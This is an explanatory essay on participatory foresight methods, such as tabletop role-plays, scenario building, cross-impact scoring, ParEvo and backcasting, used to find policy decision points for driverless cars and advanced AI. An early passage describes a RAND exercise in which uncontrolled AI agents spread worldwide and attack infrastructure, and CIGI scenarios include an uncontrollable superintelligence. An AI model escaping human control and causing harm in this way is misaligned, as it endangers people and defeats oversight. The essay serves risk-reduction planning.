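# Participatory exercises for finding decisions that reduce the risks of future autonomous systems

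## What are these exercises, and why hold them?

A participatory exercise is a structured event in which several people work through possible futures together by discussion, writing or role-play. Governments, companies and researchers hold them to think about technologies whose effects nobody has seen yet. RAND, an American policy research organisation, reports in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has held hundreds of them on advanced AI.

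Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe one such exercise in *Infinite Potential*. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play members of the US National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the water and power supply, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. The players must advise the President before anyone knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls, which have spread through networks worldwide. The players advise the President again and review their first recommendations.

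The driverless vehicles and the rogue agents in that story are both autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without step-by-step human direction. The story is a scenario, an internally consistent account of one possible future that people use to explore rather than to predict. The format is a role-play exercise, which practitioners often call a "tabletop exercise". Participants act for governments, companies or other parties and respond to one another's moves. A facilitator runs the session and, in many games, also decides the results of the players' actions.

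Every scenario places its technology in a society, whose institutions, politics, economy and public attitudes make up the societal context. Smith and colleagues chose a context 12 to 18 months ahead, in a country whose politics resemble today's. Other designers deliberately vary the context, because the same driverless car could do quite different damage in a city with good buses and a trusted regulator than in one with neither.

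There is some dispute about who counts as a stakeholder. Strategy textbooks usually mean the people and groups that a firm depends on and that depend on it. Andersen, Hansen and Selin (2021) preferred a wider definition in *Stakeholder inclusion in scenario planning*, their review of 30 articles on European projects. They included anyone who can affect the thing in question or is affected by it, even people with no say in the decision. Unlike the textbook definition, theirs includes a pedestrian whom a driverless car may hit.

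Designers hope these exercises will identify decision points, moments when an identifiable actor can still make a choice that changes how much harm follows. Players in the RAND game wanted to know whether anyone could shut down the riskiest vehicles and robots without shutting down everything. For a carmaker, the decision point on that question comes well before any attack, when its engineers decide whether the vehicle will have a manual shutdown.

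The alternative is armchair assessment, in which one analyst or a small team of authors judges the risk by reading and reasoning, without structured interaction with others.

### The dilemma of control

The reason for looking for decision points, and not just listing dangers, goes back to David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who wrote around 1980. He argued that to prevent a harm, people must know that it is coming and still be able to change the technology that causes it. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. As Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) puts it, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive because firms, jobs, roads and habits have grown up around the technology. Writers on technology call this problem the Collingridge dilemma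 and its late stage lock-in.

Decision points are useful only if people can sometimes learn about a technology's risks while they can still control it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, rejects the extreme reading of the dilemma, in which this knowledge always comes too late. Regulators have done fairly well where a new technology causes harm in a familiar way, such as through exhaust fumes, and where engineers could build precautions into a small number of well-run facilities, as in civil aviation. They have done worse with risks that depend on how people and politicians respond to an innovation, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

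Autonomous systems fall on both sides of that divide. A car crash is a familiar mechanism, whoever or whatever is driving. But how a city changes once cars can drive around empty depends on people's behaviour, and general-purpose AI agents are an extremely diffuse capability. The dilemma is severe in the last two cases, so it is useful to ask when somebody will know enough to choose, while the choice is still open.

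An exercise can give people a rough imitation of knowledge that usually comes late, by having them spend an afternoon dealing with imagined consequences. It can also turn up choices that keep a technology controllable for longer, which is closer to what Collingridge wanted. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many scholars cite the dilemma but skip the remedies, which include keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can later correct, and managing entrenchment. None of these requires an accurate forecast, which is useful because imagining a robot insurgency doesn't show whether one will happen.

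### Where the methods came from

Armies used wargames long before there were exercises about software, and the lasting contribution of those games is a live opponent who tries to defeat the player's plan. In the 1950s, RAND researchers applied the idea to politics in the "Cold War Games", which *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes as the first political-military simulations. RAND's mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in these games, while its social scientists showed restraint, so even in these early games the result depended on who was playing. RAND's *A focus on gaming for research* traces the idea of the hotline between Washington and Moscow to a 1961 game, though it is a brochure for RAND's own gaming work and not a neutral source.

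Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who later founded the Hudson Institute, pioneered the written scenario. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, valued scenarios because they force analysts to deal with details that are easy to miss in abstract reasoning. He also thought they give a feel for "branching points dependent upon critical choices", which are very nearly what we now call decision points. He admitted that a scenario may not help with the possibilities it leaves out. Kahn was describing a tool for analysts, and Andersen and colleagues found no particular interest in stakeholders in the earliest scenario literature.

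The oil company Royal Dutch Shell introduced managers to scenarios, and its response to the 1973 oil crisis made the technique popular in business (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*). Shell's planners used several scenarios side by side, so managers had to ask how one plan would fare in each.

The Delphi survey was another RAND invention of the 1950s. Unlike players in a wargame, the experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, then read a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. This pools many judgements while making it harder for the most senior person to sway the rest. Participatory technology assessment changed who takes part. In a 2010 definition quoted in *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), Richard Sclove wanted it to serve "people who are otherwise minimally represented" in decisions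 about technology.

### Formats and purposes

Present-day exercises borrow from all of these, and most take one of four formats.

In a discussion workshop, people analyse a scenario together, usually without playing roles. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a workshop that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) describes a workshop on the semiconductor industry in which groups imagined an ideal future and then worked out what each kind of stakeholder would have to do to reach it.

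In a story-writing exercise for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), participants each wrote an optimistic story about AI reducing harm in their own field, then read it aloud for discussion. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a citizens' panel on fibre-optic sensing whose members worked in small groups to imagine whole worlds based on pairs of extremes, such as audited government surveillance and surveillance with no oversight.

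Some exercises use role-play. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report on simulated cabinet crises they ran for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. MIT Wargaming Lab's *Flagship Games* describes a game with four opposing teams. Other exercises are citizen dialogues, which ask members of the public for their views. Driverless vehicles have been a common subject of these dialogues, including the French debate covered in Missions Publiques' *Autonomous mobility and vehicles* and the UK government's *CAV (connected and autonomous vehicles) public acceptability dialogue*.

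| Format | Size | Length | Usual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion workshop | Experts and officials, split into small groups | One day (CIGI) or two (*Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem*) | A shared analysis; measures for each stakeholder group |
| Collaborative story-writing | Individuals or small groups within one workshop | About an hour (*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*) to a morning (*Informing research priorities*) | Stories or imagined worlds, and the talk they provoke |
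| Role-play | 10 to 16 people (Smith and colleagues), 15 to 20 (Shamir and colleagues) or 30 (MIT Wargaming Lab) | Two hours to two days | A record of moves and arguments; lists of missing plans and capabilities |
| Citizen dialogue | More than 350 people across five cities (Missions Publiques) | One day, or an evening, a full day and a half day (UK government) | Public hopes and worries; conditions for acceptance |

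The format of an exercise affects the discussion and proposals it produces. *Violet Teaming in Practice* (2026) describes a pilot expert workshop on AI governance in which each session was built around a story, with roles and constraints, instead of a general discussion of a technology. The organisers report fewer unproductive "what if" debates and more specific proposals. They base this on practical experience and ran no controlled comparison.

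Two exercises with the same format can still have quite different jobs. Elizabeth Bartels, a designer of national security games, distinguished four purposes for policy games in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise:

- **System exploration** draws out experts' mental models of a problem and of how it may develop.
- **Alternative conditions** games change the circumstances, so that researchers can see whether the players decide differently.
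- **Innovation** games look for options that break with the status quo.
- **Evaluation** games judge the players' actions against a standard.

A search for decision points across several future societies relies mainly on exploration and on varying the conditions, because researchers want to know which choices mattered and whether they matter in every society or just one. Inventing options is a secondary purpose. Readers can mistake one purpose for another, for instance by treating a session that produced a clever new policy as proof that the policy works.

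### The case for taking part

Defenders of games still use an argument that Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, made in "The Role of War Games and Exercises", an essay in the 1987 book *Managing Nuclear Operations*. The blog post *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) reprints the passage. Schelling grants that games motivate people and let players try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but says these benefits do not rule out that ordinary analysis could reach the same insights. Schelling then offers what the essay calls an impossibility theorem, that no person, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". In a game, an opponent has other things in mind and acts on them, and the player has to deal with the result.

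A veteran of American crisis games described such a surprise to the Boston broadcaster WGBH. The designers of the veteran's first game planned to study the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, the US nuclear bomber and missile force, because they expected a European crisis to go nuclear almost at once. Over many games, little ever happened at headquarters. This overturned a firm expectation, but only about how players behave, and players know that no real missiles will fly.

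Schelling's theorem applies to groups as well as individuals, since a dozen officials cannot list what would occur to none of them. It also doesn't count against an analyst who reads widely and sends drafts to hostile colleagues, because that analyst is also drawing on other people's ideas. Schelling's full claim goes further, to insights that people could not get from "analysis, reflection, and discussion". If that is right, it favours role-play, where someone actually makes the unexpected move, but does little to support the discussion workshop. The blog post instead uses the theorem to defend structured economic models, which also make their users consider causes they might have missed.

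In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) observes that predictions by experts from a single discipline tend to fare poorly, partly because each expert sees only part of the problem and misses hidden feedback. Avin considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, and also helped to create a role-play game about AI. Others object to expert-driven assessment itself. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) cites scholars who want a more inclusive approach than top-down regulation by risk category. Much of this rests on the idea that it is only fair for people who bear a risk to have a say in it, which could be true even if their participation uncovered no new risks.

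### The case for the armchair

An analyst working alone needs only a desk and some time, but a full-scale wargame can take more than a week to play and a year or longer to plan, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. An old RAND memorandum on crisis games judged their cost moderate compared with other research techniques. A two-hour tabletop exercise takes far less time, but it still occupies a dozen busy people for an afternoon.

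An analyst can also apply the same standard to every future under study, which is hard to do in an exercise. Of the four runs that Smith and colleagues report, one had 11 current or former government people and no analysts, while another had 11 analysts and one government staffer. The team also made small changes to the scenario between runs. If two runs had ended differently, nobody could have said whether the players or the changes to the scenario were the cause. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other dangerous industries, similarly criticizes scenario analysis for giving no guidance on how to choose and combine a scenario's driving forces, which makes the results depend heavily on the participants' expertise.

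A game's findings are also harder to check than those of a written assessment. A reader can dispute an assessment's premises one at a time, but a game's findings depend on what happened in the room, as notetakers recorded it. According to *Wargaming research*, many professional wargamers consider their craft an art that nobody can evaluate systematically, which gives a minister little help in deciding whether to believe the result. Rank can also affect what participants say, since a junior analyst may hesitate to contradict a former deputy secretary in the room. An analyst working alone at a desk does not face that pressure.

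Defenders of participation can fairly reply that a consistent analyst will consistently miss the same things. Bartels, in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, recommends using games together with modelling and other exercises, since a game cannot predict how a new weapon will perform or what it will cost. That is sensible advice for anyone who has the resources for both, but it does not establish how many decision points a group would find that a careful analyst would miss. Finding out requires giving both the same problem and comparing their answers.

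## How do participants build the future societies?

Before anyone can search for decision points across several future societies, someone has to invent those societies. Participants occasionally do this themselves, but more often the organisers' staff write the scenarios beforehand and participants discuss, correct or vote on them. Whoever writes the scenarios also decides which dangers can appear in them.

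### The same machine in different societies

Suppose a driverless car's camera misses pedestrians when the sun is low. If a country requires every operator to report crashes to one regulator, somebody may spot the pattern after a few near misses and order a recall. Without such reports, each crash looks like bad luck and the fleet keeps growing. The number of people hurt by the same fault therefore depends on who tracks crashes, who can order cars off the road and how many people ride in them.

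In *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) make the general argument with a thought experiment about the atomic bomb. In reality, the physicist Leo Szilard filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945, near the end of World War II. An arms race between two blocs followed. If physicists had made the same discoveries in the early 1930s, the bomb would have appeared during a time of mass unemployment and rising extremism, with Germany about to rearm and Japan seeking dominance in Asia.

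The two authors do not claim to know what would have happened next. Governments might have used the bomb early in regional wars, or its existence might have deterred a larger war. Either way, someone in 1930 who understood fission perfectly but had no view on where German or Japanese politics was heading could not have predicted what effect the bomb would have.

Nobody can test a counterfactual like this, and it doesn't help decide which features of a society matter most. But it changes the society while holding the technology fixed, which many AI scenarios don't do.

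Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose to write two sets of scenarios, one about the technology and one about the society, and then "inject" each technology into each society. Their example uses software that finds hidden links between research fields. The software speeds up collaboration in a university that rewards work across departments, though researchers may come to rely on it too much. Hardly anyone uses it in a university that keeps its departments apart. Virmajoki and Laakkonen wrote these outcomes themselves, so the example shows how the method is structured but not what a group would do with it.

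Two scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) show what planners miss if they vary only the technology. AI progress slows in both. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt AI, job losses stay within certain sectors, and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, open models are widespread, many more organisations adopt AI, job losses are considerable, and security measures struggle. A planner who looked only at the pace of progress would have treated them as one scenario. The outcomes in both are expert judgements rather than observations.

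### Two uncertainties, four societies

The simplest way to build societies in a workshop is to cross two uncertainties. Participants list the forces that could shape the society, such as the economy, the regulator or the public mood. They pick two that matter a lot and could plausibly go either way, then describe both ends of each in concrete terms. For example, a "strong regulator" might be one that can order a whole fleet off the road within a day, and "high trust" might mean that most parents would send a child to school in a driverless car.

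Crossing the two gives four societies. The group writes a short account of each one, including its politics and its economy, and only then puts the technology into it. Here is how the faulty camera might fare:

| Society | What happens with the same faulty camera |
|---|---|
| Strong regulator, high trust | Many people ride. Operators report the first crashes and the regulator orders a recall within weeks. |
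| Strong regulator, low trust | The recall is just as fast, but few people ride. Most keep driving themselves, and go on having the crashes that a repaired fleet might have prevented. |
| Weak regulator, high trust | Many people ride and nobody collects the crash reports. The fault spreads as the fleet grows. |
| Weak regulator, low trust | Few people ride, so the fault hurts fewer. Nobody fixes it, and the riders are mostly people with no other transport. |

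These outcomes are invented, and participants in a real workshop would argue over every row. In this table, public trust reduces harm where the regulator is strong and increases it where the regulator is weak, so a campaign to build trust in driverless cars could help one society but cause deaths in another.

The method is quick, and people can remember four societies. However, it considers only two uncertainties. Adding more soon becomes unmanageable, since five two-way uncertainties give 32 combinations and nine give 512. The two uncertainties may also not be independent. If a strong regulator tends to create trust, a society with a strong regulator and low trust may be unlikely to last.

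### Which combinations hold together?

Cross-impact balance deals with both problems by looking for combinations that support themselves. Participants take each possible state of the society and score how far it favours (plus) or hinders (minus) each state of the other factors. With the same two uncertainties, an invented set of scores might look like this:

| If the society has... | High trust | Low trust | Strong regulator | Weak regulator |
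|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong regulator | +2 | −2 | | |
| Weak regulator | −1 | +1 | | |
| High trust | | | +1 | −1 |
| Low trust | | | +2 | −2 |

A combination is consistent if every state in it scores at least as well as its alternative, given the rest of the combination. With two factors, participants look up a single score for each state, whereas with more factors they would add up the scores it receives from all the other states.

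Take the society with a strong regulator and high trust. A strong regulator favours high trust over low trust (+2 against −2), and high trust favours a strong regulator over a weak one (+1 against −1). Each supports the other, so the society is consistent. The other three fail:

- With a strong regulator and low trust, the regulator's work raises trust (+2 against −2), so low trust does not last.
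- With a weak regulator and high trust, the weak regulator erodes trust (−1 against +1), and high trust favours a stronger regulator as well.
- With a weak regulator and low trust, the weak regulator does keep trust low, but low trust strongly favours a strong regulator (+2 against −2). In this invented country, angry voters demand one.

Now suppose that a participant disputes the last judgement. The participant argues that distrustful voters elect politicians who cut the regulator's budget, so low trust should give a strong regulator −1 and a weak regulator +1. Under these scores, a weak regulator and low trust support each other, so that society becomes consistent too. The society with a strong, trusted regulator is still consistent, and the two mixed societies are still inconsistent.

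One contested judgement about how voters behave can add a society to the set or remove one, in this case a society in which nobody fixes the camera. A group that deferred to its most senior member would never see the society it had removed. It is sensible to record the disagreement and calculate the scores under each judgement.

The revised scores also show that, in the society with a strong regulator and low trust, the regulator raises trust while distrust weakens the regulator. If trust recovers before the budget cuts come, the society settles with a strong regulator and high trust; otherwise, it settles with a weak regulator and low trust. This society is therefore a promising place to look for a decision point.

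An "inconsistent" society is therefore unstable but still possible. Public attitudes can take years to change, and a carmaker may launch its fleet in the meantime. All four societies from the two-by-two grid are still worth testing, including any that score as inconsistent.

AI projects have used morphological analysis, a simpler relative of this method in which people list all the combinations and strike out those that seem incompatible. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no questions about advanced AI, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, and staff discarded pairs and triplets of answers they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant.

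One of CFG's rules excludes an escalating AI race between the US and China unless AI can already automate AI research. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 combinations. The rule is questionable, because a government can race towards a capability just because it fears a rival will get there first. Virmajoki and Laakkonen recount that in 1939 a letter warning of possible German work on an atomic bomb was enough to make the United States speed up its nuclear research, six years before such a bomb existed.

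### Futures written in turns

ParEvo, a web application for groups, does away with the scoring and lets participants write the futures themselves. Davies, Beard and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling the Participatory Exploration of Alternative Futures With ParEvo*, describe how it works:

1. The facilitator writes an opening paragraph.
2. Each participant anonymously writes a paragraph about what happens next, without seeing what the others are writing.
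3. Everyone reads the new paragraphs, and each participant picks one to continue, again anonymously.
4. A branch that nobody continues becomes extinct, and no one may go back to it. A branch that several people continue splits.
5. After the last round, participants pick out the surviving storylines that they find most and least likely, and most and least desirable.

In an exercise on driverless cars, the opening paragraph might describe a city on the day it licenses its first fleet. One participant might write about a bus company going bankrupt, and another about a mayor who hides a crash. Participants thus develop the societal context as they write the story, whereas the two-by-two matrix would have fixed it in advance.

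The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge ran two of these exercises, each with eight rounds. Neither was about autonomous systems, so they show how the method works but provide no evidence about driverless cars or AI.

| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected contributions | 88 | 80 |
| Share that participants made | 93% | 96% |
| First-round branches that survived to the end | 4 | 2 |
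| Links between surviving storylines | 53 | 30 |
| Share of possible pairings of contributors that occurred | 61% | 70% |

Participants evidently persisted with the task. The links measure how different the surviving futures were, since storylines that diverge early have more separate steps between them than storylines that share most of their history. By that measure, participants in Exercise 1 explored more widely. Davies and colleagues nevertheless describe Exercise 2 as slightly more exploratory, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. They add that it is difficult to tell because participants could not see one another's choices. Judging by the pairings, which occur when one participant builds on another's paragraph, contributors to Exercise 2 mixed their ideas somewhat more.

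In both exercises, participants gave opposite verdicts on some of the finished stories. For example, one person chose a future as the most desirable and another chose the same future as the least. Three storylines split the group in this way in Exercise 1, mostly over desirability, and four did in Exercise 2, mostly over likelihood. Virmajoki and Laakkonen make the same point in theory when they write that "Nothing is a collapse in itself", because a collapse is always a collapse for somebody. An organiser who sorts the futures into good and bad before the session is therefore deciding something the participants may disagree about.

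However, a future's survival is a poor guide to its importance. If ten people each chose at random among ten paragraphs, any given paragraph would have about a 35% chance of not being chosen. Participants' tastes also affect which futures survive. A slow decline in crash reporting is a serious danger but a dull story, so it could easily be dropped in the first round because participants preferred to write about a robot revolt. The extinct branches are therefore also worth reading when using ParEvo to look for risks.

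### Who wrote the official AI scenarios?

Staff drafted all of the best-known official and think-tank scenarios on AI, and outsiders had varying amounts of influence.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs an Expert Group on AI Futures. In August 2023, OECD staff began surveying the group on a list of 131 possible risks, benefits and policy solutions that members had helped to refine. Staff then selected the items that scored in the top fifth for importance and the top half for "actionability", meaning how much like-minded governments could do about them (OECD, 2023). They used these items to draft lists of desirable and undesirable futures and asked the members to react.

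The actionability filter is convenient for a body that advises governments, but it removes dangers that experts thought governments could do little about, some of which might have been preventable at an earlier decision point. Members also raised the problem of context, and one said that the same scenario would unfold differently depending on a country's politics, geography and economy.

The group then held exercises to find actions that would steer away from the undesirable futures, according to a later summary (OECD, 2024). By March 2025, it was planning scenarios about how AI itself may evolve and how it may affect particular sectors (OECD, 2025).

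*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the OECD in February 2026, describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. OECD staff drafted them after interviewing nine technical experts, and the Expert Group's feedback led to refinements. All eight interview questions concerned what AI will be able to do and how much human help it will need, and none asked about the society that would be using it. The scenarios therefore vary only the technology, and a workshop that used them would have to supply the societies itself.

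Such work also becomes outdated quickly. In the stalled scenario, AI stays at roughly its October 2025 level, which the models of 2026 have already passed.

CFG's outside experts had more effect. The think tank showed its drafts to 20 people from universities, civil society and government, and deliberately left out anyone who worked directly for industry. Staff had assumed that an AI arms race would end in open conflict. Some of the experts thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, so CFG wrote both endings. CFG's *The future of AI* presents the final five scenarios with two endings each, sorted by how fast AI develops and how far one actor dominates it.

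Staff had already chosen which factors could vary, though. Their first list of 25 included a public backlash against AI and a global economic crisis. They dropped both from the final nine as "upstream" causes, which matter mainly through their effects on other factors. This is a reasonable way to avoid double counting, but it removes two of the most important ways future societies could differ.

CIGI wrote the scenarios before the workshop it held with Canada's Privy Council Office. It combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition among developers to get 30 possible scenarios. It selected five, ranging from a stall in AI progress to an uncontrollable superintelligence, and described them in a background paper that participants received in advance. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day discussing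 what each scenario would mean, and could later comment on the draft report.

CIGI's participants had almost no say in which futures they discussed, but they had considerable influence over what those futures contained. CIGI lists political conditions, the competence of public administration and economic crises among the variables it mostly left out, and participants put some of them back. The group that discussed the stall concluded that the pace at which people adopt AI would transform national security even without better AI. In the group that discussed a single controllable superintelligence, some participants pointed out that many of the world's problems persist for lack of political will rather than lack of good ideas.

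Outsiders had most influence over the UK government's scenarios, at least in the original 2023 version, to which more than 70 experts contributed. Checking each outcome against every other reduced the 32 combinations of five uncertainties to 13. The experts then voted for the five combinations they judged most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science kept the same general method for its 2026 update but, after comments from peer reviewers, separated job losses from AI adoption. Members of the public took part only once there were scenarios to show them, in a study of public perceptions included in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report HTML (Annex C)*.

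### Is the choice of scenarios political?

An official who works through five futures will prepare for those five, so leaving one out has much the same effect as a policy decision. Critics can fairly object that a small staff decides what to leave out without anyone noticing.

CFG's choices justify the worry. The think tank left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models for free and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It omitted this outcome "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers and the set of scenarios had to stay small. A minister who reads the scenarios to decide whether to restrict open models will therefore learn more about their dangers than their benefits.

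Another of CFG's rules discards futures in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no treaty exists. The staff thought these conditions contradicted one another, but all three can be true if the leading developer is Chinese. The rule therefore also discards futures in which a Chinese developer leads by at least a year and there is no treaty. There is no sign that anyone intended this, and a Chinese reviewer would probably have caught it quickly.

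CIGI favoured extreme scenarios because planners tend to neglect them, and three of its five involve superintelligence. The report's main finding is that governments must prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence. That may well be right, but the workshop is weak evidence for it because the organisers chose to include superintelligence in the scenarios.

Some procedures make the choice of societies easier to challenge, though none makes it neutral. Outsiders could find the problem with the Chinese front-runner only because CFG published the factors it discarded and its reasons. The British exercise put the final choice to a vote instead of leaving it to the drafting team, although the voters were still experts. Where people disagree about how a society would react, organisers can keep both versions, as CFG did with its two endings to the arms race. They can also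 reserve a place for a society that participants propose on the day, which takes about an hour and tests whether the staff missed something.

The OECD and CFG both refuse to assign probabilities to their scenarios. This stops readers from fixing on the most likely one, but a future missing from the set still gets no attention.

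## How is a decision point found?

Once workshop participants have built their societies, they can fill a wall with notes about dangers in an hour, but most of the notes are not yet useful. After an afternoon with the faulty camera, they might have written "pedestrians at risk when the sun is low" and "governments should strengthen oversight". Both may be true, but a transport minister who read them would still not know what to do next.

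A decision point has to pass four tests:

1. A named actor has the power to choose.
2. The options open to that actor lead to different amounts of harm.
3. The choice closes later, or becomes costly.
4. A signpost, which is an observable event that shows which future is arriving, tells the actor that the decision is due.

The note about pedestrians describes a risk but no choice. The note about oversight is a general recommendation that could apply to any government and almost any measure, at any time. A better note would be "Before any company runs more than 500 delivery robots in the city, the council must decide whether licences will require crash reports." This has an actor, two options and a deadline based on a number that a clerk can count. The group still has to argue that crash reports would reduce harm.

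Worksheets often don't lead to a decision point. The University of Sheffield's *Future Scenario Mapping Template* has rows for a future system's goals, processes, technology, stakeholders and culture, and ends with benefits and "Costs/Risks". It is a reasonable way to describe a system, but it has no row for who could change the system, what options they have or when they must decide. A group could therefore fill in every box and list the risks without identifying a decision.

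Facilitators can use several procedures to find a decision point. *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK Government Office for Science's manual for policymakers, gives steps and timings for most of them.

### Working backwards

Backcasting starts from a described future and works backward to the steps that would lead to it. *The Futures Toolkit* recommends 8 to 16 people and four to five hours, spread over two workshops. The facilitator presents the future and asks how it differs from today. The group then works out what had to happen for that future to arrive, and what had to happen before that, back to the present. Participants put the events on a timeline, pick out the critical ones and score each as wholly, partly or not at all in their control. For events outside their control, they write down who does control them.

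The last question is the useful one because participants answer it by naming an actor. The score alone can mislead. For example, a transport ministry would mark the design of a robot's brakes as outside its control, even though the manufacturer's engineers control it completely.

The manual assumes that the group wants the future it starts from. To reduce harm, a group can also start from a future it wants to avoid. For example, it might imagine a city where delivery robots keep injuring people and the council cannot remove them, because nobody else delivers medicines any more. Before that, the pharmacies had closed their own delivery services. Earlier still, the council had licensed a single operator, after writing the terms of the licence. The council's choice of terms is a good candidate for a decision point.

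In another version, which takes 90 minutes, one group builds a timeline forward from today while another builds one backward from the future, and neither looks at the other's board for half an hour. The manual's claim that blending the two "will identify key decision points" is optimistic. If the forward group expects the council to limit fleets in 2029 and the backward group needed limits by 2027, the gap shows that the council is on course to choose too late, but not that the limits would have prevented any injuries.

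Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports a large recent attempt at working backwards, a workshop held in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. The Partnership, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with unions and civil society, ran it with the Windfall Trust, which works on the economics of AI. Of the 46 leaders who took part, about a third came from industry and most of the others from unions and civil society groups. They worked back from two versions of 2030 to actions worth starting in 2026 whichever version came about.

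Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, published before the event, defines the two futures. In the Slow future, AI's progress slows and its use stays concentrated in office work. Underemployment, contract work and unstable incomes spread without showing up in the headline unemployment figures. In the Fast future, AI and robotics advance so quickly that jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, and the gains go to owners of assets before tax and welfare systems can adapt.

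Small groups amended a list of draft recommendations and then voted. Participants who discussed the United States favoured taxing AI-generated wealth, extending collective bargaining, reforming unemployment insurance and expanding training. Those who discussed the rest of the world favoured open-source models trained on local data, and procurement rules that protect workers. One American proposal was to expand existing programmes such as Medicare and Social Security, in case the Fast future left too little time to set up new ones. This could become a decision point, because Congress could act on it and the choice gets harder with delay.

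Participants voted for the proposals they found most promising, which may not be the ones that would prevent the most harm in each future. American participants generally wanted training in both futures, while participants in the global discussions mostly saw it as useful in the Slow one. Many people also worried that the proposals might be too small for the Fast future. The organisers had asked for "no-regrets" actions, but an action can be worth taking in both futures and still be far from enough in one of them.

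*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in June 2024 at which RAND and the Long Run Institute tried adding history to this kind of exercise. The 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, officials and two former members of Congress, and most already had some connection to the organisers. Half of them worked back from Rising Choir, a hopeful scenario for 2045 in which an AI tool gathers the opinions of billions of people and supports direct democracy. The others worked back from The Singularis, in which AI-enhanced and unenhanced people live in harmony and work ten hours a week.

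Each group imagined that it had written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how, to everyone's surprise, AI had let humanity flourish. A professional journalist interviewed each group's spokesperson as if they were the author. Over lunch, staff of the Long Run Institute presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that followed new technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth century. The groups then reworked their stories.

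In the morning, participants mostly criticised the scenarios. Their afternoon discussion was broader, and the Rising Choir group discussed how twentieth-century institutions might need to change. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped. It may have, but participants might well have moved on anyway after spending the morning on their objections. There was no comparison group or formal evaluation, and the organisers suggest both for next time.

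The workshop's policy conclusions were broad: governance that balances innovation with the public good, new approaches to antitrust and more international cooperation. None of these passes the four tests. The Singularis group came closer in the morning, when it imagined patients with chronic diseases asking for AI augmentations, regulators approving them as treatments, and the treatments gradually becoming enhancements. A medical regulator could decide where treatment ends, and would find this harder once many patients had augmentations that went further. The first application for a device that does more than restore normal health would be an obvious signpost. The group raised the question of where treatment ends, but the organisers left it out of their conclusions.

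### Working forwards

In a Three Horizons exercise, the facilitator draws three curves on a timeline: the present system, which fades; the future system, which grows; and the transition between them. Participants start with the present and the future, and leave the transition until last. *The Futures Toolkit* specifies at least ten people and three and a half hours for the exercise.

Participants begin with what they take for granted today, such as a delivery van having a driver whom the police can fine. Next, they add signs of change that are already visible, such as driverless delivery robots. Then they pair a feature of the present with the change that threatens it, and ask what anyone could do before the change is complete. For the van driver and the robot, someone might propose requiring a human to walk beside every robot for the first two years.

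People will disagree about that proposal, which is the point of the exercise. A courier may see it as a sensible precaution, while a robot company may see it as a way to preserve the old system by making the new one unaffordable. Their argument shows who would have to choose, and between what. The manual is less clear about the third curve, which it treats as both what is emerging and what people aspire to. Delivery robots may be emerging whether or not anybody wants them, so a facilitator looking for harm should mark the two separately.

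A futures wheel explores the consequences of a single event. At least six people write the event in the middle of a sheet and repeatedly ask what happens next, finishing each ring of consequences before starting another. One line might start with the council licensing delivery robots, which then crowd the pavements. Wheelchair users move into the road, and a car hits one of them. Participants then look for the links that depend on someone's choice. Here, the robots crowd the pavements only if the council doesn't limit their number.

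The wheel takes only about 90 minutes and is good at finding side effects, but it is bad at showing which ones are likely because every bubble on the sheet looks the same. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 34% chance of happening.

### Testing the same options in every society

A group finds candidate choices by working backwards and forwards. To find out whether a choice matters, the group has to try the same options in each society.

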